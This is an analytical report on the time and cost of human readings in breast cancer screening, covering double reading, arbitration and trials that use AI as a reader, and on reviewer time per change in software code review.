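Two other studies give reading times for both techniques. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, from a trial in Oslo, gives median times for cancer-free examinations that every reader scored as normal; readings of cancers took much longer. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography*, twelve readers were slower with both techniques than those in Bergen. Readers experienced in tomosynthesis were only slightly faster than novices.

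| Study and method | Mammogram, seconds | Tomosynthesis, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen, software clock on each case | 41 (median 26) | 71 (median 54) |
| Gateshead, whole batches | 40 | not timed |
| Stopwatch, viewing only | median 17 | median 66 |
| Oslo, normal examinations only | median 25 | median 62, with mammogram |
| Twelve-reader study | 55 (median 46) | 123 (median 110), with mammogram |

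The Bergen means are the most useful figures for costing because they cover the whole reading in a working screening programme. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either saw anything suspicious, at least two radiologists discussed it. Discussions took an average of 2 minutes 12 seconds for a mammogram and 3 minutes 12 seconds for tomosynthesis. Assuming two people in each discussion, the average mammogram took about 102 seconds of radiologists' time in total and the average tomosynthesis examination about 167, even though fewer tomosynthesis cases went to discussion. At £110 an hour, that costs £3.10 per mammogram and £5.09 per tomosynthesis examination.

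The table has no row for computed tomography (CT). The 3.6 hours that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured for lung CT scans is elapsed time, not handling time. Mammogram times are a poor substitute because a CT reader has to scroll through slices, as in tomosynthesis. Conclusions about the value of AI may not carry over from mammograms to CT. *Cost effectiveness of radiologist reading of chest CT scans*, a British modelling study of software that finds and measures lung nodules, concluded that for patients with symptoms, radiologists working without the software cost less and achieved better health outcomes.

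### Why chest X-ray times differ sixfold

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that 227 radiologists spent a mean of 167 seconds on each chest X-ray. (This Agarwal is an MIT economist, not the Meta employee of the same surname.) In a study led by Eun Kyoung Hong at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with reports drafted by AI. Their average time per X-ray fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 by the end, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). The mean in the first study is about six and a half times the starting average in Hong's.

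Much of the gap probably comes from what the radiologists had to record. In the experiment, they used sliders to give the probability of eight broad types of abnormality, each covering more specific conditions. For each condition they couldn't rule out, they also had to say whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In about half the cases, they also had clinical notes, vital signs and laboratory results to read. Hong's radiologists started with a draft that listed the findings but contained no impression or recommendations, and they could approve it unchanged.

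Neither figure is a good estimate for an ordinary hospital reading. Filling in the sliders slowed the radiologists in the experiment, but they had no earlier images to compare, because the researchers chose only patients without previous X-rays. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 156 seconds. The radiologists had no time limit and were not told that the software was logging their active time.

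Reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start of Hong's study to 19.3 at the end, but practice could explain some or all of the drop, because these figures don't compare readings with and without an AI draft. Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists also sped up as they got used to the software. Their AI supplied probabilities instead of a draft and made readings about 4% slower, perhaps because it gave the radiologists more to read without reducing what they had to enter.

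The radiologists in Hong's study also became more willing to accept the drafts, approving 54.6% without changes at the start and 60.2% by the end. This would save time whether or not the extra approvals were correct. Overall, they accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers' caution that the shorter times may not be a clinically meaningful improvement. A real saving of the full 6.5 seconds would free about 180 hours of radiologists' time per 100,000 X-rays.

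### What buyers pay for a reading

Agarwal and colleagues recruited most of their radiologists through teleradiology companies, which supply hospitals with remote radiologists. They paid the companies between $7.50 and $13.00 a case. At $10 a case and 167 seconds, the price is about $3.60 a minute, or $216 an hour. That price covers the company's overheads and profit as well as the radiologist's pay. Some radiologists could also win a $120 bonus for accuracy, worth another $2 a case to a winner who had read 60 cases. Only about 14% of the participants were based in the United States, so the $3.60 does not measure American pay.

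A price per case is only informative alongside the time the case takes. If a radiologist earned $10 for a reading of 25.8 seconds, the rate would be $23 a minute. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays a professional fee for interpreting an image, separately from the cost of taking it. The fee covers the radiologist's work, practice expenses and malpractice insurance. It depends on the type of examination, not on how long a particular patient's images take to read. Dividing the fee by a measured reading time gives the radiologist's revenue per minute, not the cost.

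### Where the £4.83 comes from

British estimates usually start from the cost of staff. Wild, Yi and colleagues, in *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, a conference abstract from November 2026, assume that one human reading of a mammogram costs £4.83. They give no source for this figure, but their AI price of £4.72 is the same as in an earlier model by Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023), *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues got the price from Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes the AI system they studied.

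In the earlier model, a human reading costs £5.90, based on £110 for an hour of a consultant's time and 27 scans an hour. Those two numbers alone give £4.07, but the £5.90 also includes overheads and training, according to the paper. The £4.83 may be a variant of the same calculation, which would imply either a consultant costing £130 an hour at 27 scans an hour, or 158 seconds per scan at £110 an hour.

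Twenty-seven scans an hour allows 133 seconds for each, more than three times the 40 seconds measured in Gateshead. The longer time is consistent with a report by IT Brief UK, a technology news site, that an NHS specialist reviews about 5,000 scans a year and has about four hours a week set aside for the work. That comes to 2 to 2.5 minutes a scan over 42 to 52 working weeks. The 133 seconds therefore looks like the paid time available per scan, while the 40 seconds is handling time. If both figures are right, readers spend about 30% of the paid time reading scans, and the rest presumably goes on discussions, paperwork and breaks. Pricing only the 40 seconds at £110 an hour gives £1.22 a scan, which is too low if the NHS also has to pay for the other 93 seconds.

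One other model gives a much lower price per reading, and another gives a much higher one. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 35,229 human readings at €61,729, or €1.75 each. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) uses £25.11 per reading for the NHS.

| Estimate | Cost of one human reading | Time that this would buy at £110 an hour |
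|---|---|---|
| Lyth and colleagues | €1.75 (about £1.50) | 49 seconds |
| £110 an hour divided by 27 scans | £4.07 | 133 seconds |
| Wild and colleagues | £4.83 | 158 seconds |
| Vargas-Palacios and colleagues | £5.90 | 193 seconds |
| Hill and Roadevin | £25.11 | 13.7 minutes |

The Swedish price is close to the cost implied by the measured handling times, but Hill and Roadevin's is far above that cost. They started from national salaries and adjusted for the mix of staff, their workload, the use of temporary doctors and the need for arbitration. These adjustments do not seem to explain why a reading that takes under a minute would cost as much as nearly 14 minutes of a consultant's time. Their £41 for taking the mammogram also includes one reading, so they may have counted some of the work twice.

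These differences can determine whether AI appears to save money on reading. In the Swedish model, AI removed 11,810 human readings for every 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. This saved €20,703, but the AI licence cost €20,840. Hill and Roadevin allowed £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff oversight, a total of £5.91 per screen. If a human reading costs £25.11, AI saves about £19 each time it replaces a reader, not counting the cost of any disagreements.

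### The English model of one reader plus AI

Wild and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Adelphi Values PROVE, used a simulation to estimate the most that the NHS could justify paying for an AI system to replace the second human reader. They modelled 100,000 women over their lifetimes, with screening every three years from age 50 to 68.

| | Two human readers | One human reader plus AI |
|---|---|---|
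| Reading cost per screen | £9.66 | £9.55 |
| Sensitivity | 86.1% | 89.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.5% |

In the main scenario, AI saved £8.19 per woman and prevented 24 cancer deaths per 100,000 women. It also added 0.0021 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per woman, equivalent to about 18 hours in full health.

Cheaper reading accounts for very little of the £8.19. Replacing a person with AI saves 11p a screen, or 77p for a woman who attends all seven screenings. The rest must come from the better accuracy assumed in the model, which reduces the cost of follow-up tests and may change the cost of treatment.

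Better accuracy can also justify paying far more for AI than for the reader it replaces. Wild and colleagues value a QALY at £35,000, so the health gain is worth £73.50 per woman. Adding the £8.19 and dividing by seven screenings gives nearly £12 per screening. On this rough calculation, which ignores discounting and missed appointments, the AI price could rise from £4.72 to about £16 before the benefit disappeared. Hill and Roadevin, like Vargas-Palacios and colleagues, value a QALY at £20,000, which makes the same health gain worth £42.

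The researchers then varied the AI's sensitivity from 80% to 100% and its specificity from 90% to 100% under two opposite assumptions about interval cancers, which are found between screenings. In the first, every extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer. In the second, finding more cancers at screening does not reduce interval cancers at all, so every extra detection is overdiagnosis, a cancer that would never have caused harm.

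The maximum justified price ran from £1.37 to £129.41 in the first scenario and from £2.45 to £162.61 in the second. Higher specificity raised the price in both, because fewer healthy women went through unnecessary tests. Higher sensitivity raised it in the first scenario but lowered it in the second, where extra detections brought the costs and harms of treatment without benefit. The true effect on interval cancers presumably lies between the two scenarios. Until screening programmes measure that effect, the model does not support paying more for an AI system on the grounds that it finds more cancers.

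Other models support the emphasis on specificity. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues found that raising the AI's specificity from 97.3% to 99% increased its maximum justified price from £5.50 to £8.85, while raising its sensitivity by about five percentage points made little difference. Abella's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* describes a model from Singapore in which AI alone replaced both radiologists. False positives more than doubled, and total costs rose by 7% even with no human readings to pay for.

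The main result also depends on the assumption that one reader plus AI is more accurate than two readers. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues assumed almost equal accuracy, with the AI slightly less sensitive than a human reader. In their model, replacing the second reader with AI saved £4.89 but lost a little under an hour of full health per woman over her lifetime. The AI was better value in only 54% of simulation runs.

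### Pay and shortages

Vargas-Palacios and colleagues priced every reading at a consultant's rate, but radiographers make up about half the readers in British breast screening (*Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*). Hill and Roadevin give average UK salaries of £113,962 for a radiologist and £45,600 for a radiographer. With an even mix of the two, the average reader's salary would be 30% lower than a radiologist's. If the other staff costs fell in proportion, the cost of a reading would fall from £4.07 to about £2.85.

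A shortage of radiologists pushes the price of a reading up. Hill and Roadevin cite Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap that will reach 39% by 2029 if current trends continue. About a quarter of breast radiologists are likely to retire within five years. The English breast screening programme performed 1.95 million mammograms in 2023–24. Each is read twice, so they need 3.9 million readings, which would take 780 people reading 5,000 each a year. Some services already send images to outside companies or to readers at other sites.

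When a service runs out of its own readers, each extra reading costs more than the average one. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues estimated that a reading by a locum, a temporary doctor, costs £10.30. They took the £17.6 million of NHS spending on locum radiologists that they attributed to breast screening, divided it by 4 million readings (2 million examinations, each read twice), and added the resulting £4.40 to the usual £5.90. This probably understates the price, because 4 million is roughly the number of readings in the whole programme and locums do only some of them. If locums did a fifth, the £17.6 million would come to £22 a reading.

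Even at £10.30, reliance on locums increases what the NHS could justify paying for AI. The maximum price in the model rises from £5.50 with no locums to £6.28 when locums do a tenth of the readings, and to £7.16 when they do a fifth.

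## Radiology: what a second reader adds

Britain pays for two readings of each mammogram. In the United States, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In England, the second reader finds about 8 cancers per 10,000 women that the first reader missed. Two readers with arbitration also recall fewer women for tests than the first reader alone would, because arbitration dismisses many false alarms.

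### From two readings to one decision

The second reader may or may not know what the first reader decided. In English breast screening, this depends on a software setting called "blinding", which the first reader switches on or off and the second reader can change (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*). With blinding on, the screen shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

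Services also differ in who arbitrates. Cooper and colleagues used data from CO-OPS, a trial at 46 English screening centres. Thirteen centres gave disagreements to a third reader, and 33 gave them to a group of two or more. The centres that arbitrated every recall did so to limit recalls.

Arbitrators review more material than a single reader does. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of arbitrators looked at the current images and any from the previous screening, then saw the earlier readers' notes and agreed on a decision. Women they recall attend an assessment clinic, which is a separate cost from reading.

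Double reading takes more than twice as much work as single reading because some cases also go to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues count one arbitration as five single reads. At their five screening services, about 125,000 women needed 249,916 reads and 7,740 arbitrations, equivalent to 2.3 reads per woman. The same rule gives 2.2 reads per woman at the centre in Warren and colleagues' study that sent only disagreements to arbitration, and 2.6 at the centre that sent every recall. In Bergen, Norway, radiologists spent 102 seconds per woman, compared with 41 for a single reading, or 2.5 times as long.

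### Two readers who miss the same cancers

A second reader would add much more if the two readers' mistakes were independent. *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) covers 739 women with breast cancer and 8,066 without it, all screened at a Stockholm hospital between 2008 and 2015. The first readers caught 77.4% of the cancers and the second readers 80.1%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss only 4.5% of the cancers (0.226 × 0.199) and catch more than 95%. Their consensus decision caught 85%.

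Some cancers that one reader flagged may have been dismissed at consensus, but this explains only part of the shortfall. Even counting every cancer that either reader flagged, the two together caught less than 88.6%. Both therefore missed more than 11.4%, over two and a half times the rate expected if their misses were independent. The true overlap in their misses is probably larger still, because the data included a cancer that both missed only if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months.

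Both readers see the same images, and a tumour that barely shows is hard for anyone to find. The consensus was much better at removing false alarms. Specificity rose from 96.6% for the first readers to 98.5%, so the share of healthy women wrongly flagged fell from 3.4% to 1.5%.

Seeing the first reader's decision makes the second reader less independent. Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second readings for 1.12 million women. When the first reader wanted a recall, a blinded second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time and an unblinded one 33.0%. When the first reader passed the images, blinding made almost no difference. Unblinded readers were thus more likely to agree to a recall, and at many centres a recall that both readers support skips arbitration.

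Centres recalled 3.96% of women after blinded second readings and 4.16% after unblinded ones, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Blinding cannot explain the whole difference in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier reading to influence them. The centres that used blinding must therefore have differed in other ways. But at six centres that used both methods, blinding was still associated with fewer recalls.

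Even blinded readers raise many of the same false alarms. In Cooper and colleagues' data, first readers wanted to recall about 16,400 women in whom screening found no cancer, and the blinded second readers also wanted to recall about 55% of them. If the two readers' false alarms had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 4%.

Across all women, the two readers disagreed on only 3.4% to 3.6% of examinations, mainly because both cleared the great majority. These rates apply to a yes-or-no decision about recall. Two radiologists can disagree on many more points in a written CT report, so the mammography figures are a poor guide to discrepancies there.

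### What the second reading finds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), led by Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, is the largest measurement of how many cancers a second reader adds. It covers a year of routine screening of 805,206 women at 33 of the CO-OPS centres. The first reader flagged 38,295 women for recall. The second reader flagged another 11,562, and arbitration reduced the total from 49,857 to 32,863. Screening found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged, or one for every 1,284 second readings.

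Two smaller studies give similar yields. *Screening mammography* followed 54,808 women in the Copenhagen region, where disagreements were settled by consensus. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers part of the southern Netherlands, where the second reader's recalls were added to the first's.

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 women: first reader → two readers | Women recalled: first reader → two readers |
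|---|---|---|
| England, with arbitration | 8.0 → 8.8 | 4.8% → 4.1% |
| Denmark, with consensus | 6.9 → 7.6 | 3.5% → 3.1% |
| Netherlands, second reader's recalls added | 6.2 → 7.0 | 3.0% → 3.6% |

With a second reader, all three programmes found 0.7 or 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls fell where somebody reviewed the readers' disagreements and rose otherwise. A programme that only wanted fewer recalls could therefore keep a single reader and have a colleague check the roughly 5% of women that reader flags. This would avoid nearly all the second readings but miss the extra cancers.

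The English gain of 627 cancers is an upper limit because the 7,055 cancers found by screening exclude any that the first reader flagged but arbitration dismissed. A single reader would have caught those. The Danish figures include cancers that surfaced later, so they account for these misses. There, the first reader caught 379 of 578 cancers and the consensus caught 416, a net gain of 37, with 272 fewer false alarms.

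Arbitrators do dismiss real cancers. In Warren and colleagues' data, at least one of the two human readers had flagged 51 of the 371 cancers that were found after the screening, either through symptoms or at the next round. After arbitration, 21 of the 51 were still marked for recall. In some of the other 30, the reader may have suspected the wrong part of the breast and been right only by chance.

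In England, the cancers that only the second reader found were also less advanced. Of these, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 millimetres across, compared with 16.7 for the others, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding a cancer early may save a life, but small, low-grade cancers are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that experts still dispute how much these extra detections matter to patients.

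The benefit of a second reading also depends on who does it. An older Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, calculated results for every pairing of eight radiologists. The second reading found 37 more cancers, and two breast specialists accounted for 25 of them. Average sensitivity rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, but it ranged from 62% to 77% depending on the radiologist. A service with one outstanding reader may gain more by having that person do more second readings than by adding second readings in general.

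### Putting AI in the second reader's place

Researchers have tried several ways of replacing or reducing the second reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of Sweden's MASAI trial, in which most examinations had one human reader and only those with the highest AI score had two. In Germany's PRAIM study, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists still read every examination and could choose to use AI. Warren and colleagues used Google's system as the second reader. A Spanish trial, covered in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, left low-risk images with no human reader.

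| Study | Human readers when AI is in use | Cancers found per 1,000: without AI → with AI | Women recalled: without AI → with AI | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One, or two for the highest AI score | 5.0 → 6.4 | 2.0% → 2.2% (interim) | 44% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% | Both readings kept |
| Warren and colleagues, England | One, plus arbitrators | 7.6 → 7.8 | 4.2% → 3.9% | About a third, estimated |
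| Spanish trial | None for low-risk images | 6.3 → 7.3 | Up by 14.8% | 64% |

MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). According to Hall (2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading, and specificity was 98.5% with both. The recall rates in the table come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*

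These results do not show that the second reader contributed nothing. The AI sorted the examinations and, as Lund University notes, also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The marks may have helped them find more cancers than were missed for lack of a second reading, but no group in the trial had only one of these changes, so their effects can't be separated. The 44% is a reduction in the number of readings. The saving in time was probably smaller, since the readings avoided were mostly of low-risk images, which tend to be quick to read.

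MASAI also offers some evidence on whether finding more cancers at screening prevents interval cancers, which Wild and colleagues' cost model left open. HealthDay (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers and was followed by 0.21 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra detections. This ratio is uncertain, because the trial was designed to show that AI was no worse and the difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. It is closer to the model's pessimistic scenario, in which every extra detection is overdiagnosis, although some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening and so were not overdiagnosed.

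In Norwegian data, the software version used in the MASAI trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, more of those cancers would now get two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade did little for the cancers that people are most likely to miss.

PRAIM is much larger, with 463,094 women, 260,739 of whom had their images read with AI support. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, however, so the two groups may have had different rates of cancer to begin with. The study also kept both radiologists, so it measures what AI adds to double reading and cannot show what would happen with only one radiologist.

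### What happened when people had to arbitrate

When Kelly and colleagues replaced one of the two readers in their historical data with Google's system, the number of cancers flagged before arbitration rose by 18% to 20%. The human-AI pair flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had flagged. However, somebody still had to agree to those recalls at arbitration.

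Warren and colleagues tested this step by having 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases from two of the London services, and most of the gain disappeared. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, while two human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 were still flagged in the AI group and 21 in the human group. The difference between the overall detection rates, 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

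The arbitrators had understandable reasons for overruling the AI. Of the 8,732 cases, 8,148 involved no cancer. The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who did have cancer, and the researchers knew the tumour's position in 84 of them. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84 cases and only the cancer in 24, which are the clearest missed opportunities. The AI also did not use earlier mammograms. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, and an arbitrator who saw no change since the last screening had some reason to dismiss the AI's mark.

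AI creates more arbitration because its false alarms differ from those of human readers. Salim and colleagues set three commercial systems to flag 3.4% of healthy women, the same share as the first readers flagged. The best system and the first readers together flagged 7.0%, roughly the sum of their separate rates, so they hardly ever agreed on a false alarm. Their misses overlapped more, with 11.4% of cancers getting past both, compared with the 4.1% expected if the misses were independent. A service that replaces a human reader with AI therefore has many new disagreements to settle and finds fewer extra cancers than the two separate sensitivities would suggest.

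The choice of product also matters. At that setting, the best system Salim and colleagues tested caught 81.9% of cancers. The other two caught only about 67%, both well below either human reader. All three systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current ones.

In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. The second centre was already arbitrating the cases that its first reader flagged, so the AI added only the cases that it alone flagged. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which covers 275,900 mammograms, a different AI system raised the arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3%.

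### Nobody timed the 32.1% saving

Kelly and colleagues report that using AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32.1%. MedImaging describes this as a fall in the number of reads from 288,616 to 195,983. Both numbers are weighted totals, in which each arbitration counts as five reads:

> two human readers: 249,916 reads + 5 × 7,740 arbitrations = 288,616
>
> one human reader plus AI: 133,943 reads + 5 × 12,408 arbitrations = 195,983

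The actual number of screening reads fell by 46.4%, and the number of arbitrations rose by 60.3%. Reads fell by less than half because the AI could not process about 9,000 of the women's examinations, such as those with extra views or breast implants, and these still needed two people. The 32.1% is an estimate of time that depends on the factor of five, which comes from 2005 timings of 132 and 25 seconds.

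Changing the ratio changes the saving considerably.

| Time per arbitration, in single reads | Basis | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arbitration as quick as a read | 43% |
| 5 | Kelly and colleagues' assumption | 32% |
| 6.4 | Bergen timings, two people per discussion | 29% |
| 10.6 | 132 seconds each for two people | 20% |

The last row would apply if the 132 seconds was the length of a discussion between two people, both paid for their time. Most of the English centres in CO-OPS arbitrated in groups. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as 25 reads.

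The arbitrations that AI adds may, however, be unusually quick. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which AI picked out 1,345 examinations for an additional human review. Reviewers handled about 90% of them at least as fast as a routine reading, often because an earlier mammogram resolved the question. If each of the 4,668 extra arbitrations in Kelly and colleagues' data took no longer than one read, the saving would be 39%. A realistic range is therefore about 20% to 39%, and narrowing it would require timing arbitrations in a working service with a stopwatch or a software log.

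Warren and colleagues also count an arbitration as five reads but report larger savings, 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Those percentages are the time saved as a share of the time spent on screening reads alone. Including arbitration time in the starting total reduces the savings to 33% and 34%, close to Kelly and colleagues' figure. Accounting for examinations that the AI cannot process would lower both a little further.

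The saving also depends on the threshold at which the AI flags an examination. Kelly and colleagues set it using images from around 2016, on which the system recalled 6.5% of women. When they ran the system alongside normal screening at two London services in 2023, without letting it affect patients, it initially recalled 11.3% and 12.3%, probably partly because the X-ray machines were newer. If five extra recalls per 100 women all went to arbitration, the 32% saving would shrink to about 21%. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%.

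GEMINI used AI to add readings instead of removing them. The 1,345 extra reviews led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed. The yield was one cancer for every 122 reviews, about ten times that of a human second reading in the English data. Eleven cancers is a small number, but the comparison suggests that readers find more cancers in the same time by reviewing examinations selected by AI than by giving every examination a second reading.

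### Skipping the second reading, or both

In French breast cancer screening, a second radiologist reads the examinations that the first considers negative. French researchers estimated the effect of skipping that second reading for low-risk images by running an AI system on 55,589 past examinations of 42,419 women, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*. The AI rated 76.6% of the examinations low risk. Skipping their second reading would remove about 77% of second readings but only about 38% of all readings, because one radiologist would still read every examination.

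Radiology Business attributes 183 additional recalls to the AI, 12 of which led to a cancer diagnosis, and places one of those cancers in the low-risk group. An AI is unlikely to recall an examination it rated low risk, so the human second readers more likely made these recalls. If so, the second reading in France found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about a quarter of the English yield, and the proposed rule would have missed one of the 12 cancers.

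RT Medical, which identifies the software as MammoScreen and dates the images to 2015–2019, concludes that these cases could safely skip double reading. Twelve second-reader cancers are too few to establish that. The rule would have missed one of them, so its true miss rate for such cancers could be anywhere from under 1% to 38%. The study also used past decisions, so it could not test whether first readers become more or less careful when they know nobody will check their work.

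The Spanish trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, removed both human readings from images that the AI classified as low risk. It applied the AI strategy and ordinary reading to the same 31,301 women, and under the AI strategy about two-thirds of their examinations had no human reading. Detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%, so the AI strategy did not meet the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary reading on recalls.

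According to an abstract of the trial on cancer.fr, the extra recalls came from ordinary mammograms, where detection also rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall stayed about the same while the reading workload fell by 65.5%. Because tomosynthesis takes longer to read, each reading that a service can safely skip saves more of a radiologist's time.

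## Code review: reviewer time per change and defects found

In the mid-2010s, the median programmer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing colleagues' code, and the median reviewer handled four changes a week. That comes to about 39 minutes a change, or roughly $100 at $150 an hour, which is far more than a moderation decision or a mammogram reading costs. The cost of finding one defect is much harder to estimate. Cisco's figures imply about $10 and Google's about $2,100, a difference that arises mainly because "defect" means different things in the two companies' data.

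### What a reviewer does with a change

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied Google's review process in *Modern Code Review*. Developers there run automatic tests and code analysers on a change before a colleague sees it. The reviewer sees the changed lines highlighted and, after a revision, compares the new version with the old one. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revision.

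The changed lines may be a small part of what the reviewer has to understand. Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *DeputyDev*, give the example of a programmer who adds two lines to a shop's software so that it rejects any discount above 50%. The new lines are easy to read, but a careful reviewer also has to check the code that creates orders, which is somewhere else. If a loyal customer already has a 60% discount, that code will now receive an error it may not handle.

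Review software records when each change is submitted, commented on, approved and merged, but it doesn't usually record how long reviewers spend reading and thinking about the change (handling time). Researchers can therefore get elapsed time for almost any project, but rarely handling time.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), a study of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, measures "time to decision" from when a pull request opens to when it merges or closes. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses the number of comments and the time to merge as stand-ins for effort.

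Elapsed time is a poor measure of reviewer time. Khare and colleagues report on one group of 244 pull requests at their employer, the Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg. The median review took 46 minutes, but the mean was 240 hours because a few pull requests stayed open for a very long time. Elapsed times also differ between companies for reasons unrelated to reading speed. The median review at Google took under four hours, while earlier studies cited by Sadowski and colleagues found medians of about 15 to 24 hours at AMD, Microsoft and the Chrome OS project. Google expects its reviewers to respond quickly, which shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily reduce the time they spend reviewing.

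### About three hours a week

Sadowski and colleagues estimated reviewing time by logging every time a programmer opened someone else's change, viewed the diff, commented or approved. They treated actions on the same change as one session if no more than ten minutes separated each from the next, and added up the sessions over five weeks in late 2016. Programmers spent a mean of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, and a median of 2.6. The ten-minute rule can overstate reviewing time by including an eight-minute chat between two logged actions, or understate it by leaving out fifteen minutes of uninterrupted reading.

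In a more recent survey, *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) asked 100 programmers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank how long they spent on review. The median answer was similar, at about three hours a week. The middle half ranged from two to six hours, and the highest was 16. Of the respondents, 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23% expected to spend less. Khare and colleagues cite an industry figure of 41 minutes per working day, or 3.4 hours a week. Open-source programmers reported about twice as much, 6.4 hours, in a study that Sadowski and colleagues cite.

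Programmers can badly misjudge their own time. In a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, when the tools had increased it by 19%. But guessing the effect of a tool is harder than guessing weekly hours, and the agreement between Google's logs and the later survey is reassuring. Surveys that offer ranges are less useful for estimating costs. Malik, Carver and Eisty (2025), in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development*, gave 61 research software engineers options such as "1–5 hours", and the cost at the top of that range is five times that at the bottom.

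### From weekly hours to cost per change

The conversion needs the number of changes a person reviews in a week:

> cost per change reviewed = weekly hours spent reviewing × loaded wage ÷ changes reviewed per week

At Google, the median reviewer handled four changes a week, and 80% handled fewer than ten. Figures from another company suggest that four is not unusual. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company where the average active programmer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025. If people reviewed 89% of them, the highest share the study reports, and the work was spread evenly, each programmer would have reviewed between four and five a week.

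The table uses a wage of $150 an hour, which Becker and colleagues paid their experienced programmers. This is the price of an hour of skilled work, so it needs nothing added for benefits or meetings. Many employers pay less and some pay more, so the table also shows assumed rates of $75 and $200.

| Inputs | Minutes per change | At $75 an hour | At $150 | At $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google medians: 2.6 hours, 4 changes | 39 | $49 | $98 | $130 |
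| Google totals, all reviewers | 48 | $60 | $120 | $160 |
| Survey median with Google's count: 3 hours, 4 changes | 45 | $56 | $113 | $150 |
| Low case: 2 hours, 10 changes | 12 | $15 | $30 | $40 |
| High case: 6 hours, 4 changes | 90 | $113 | $225 | $300 |

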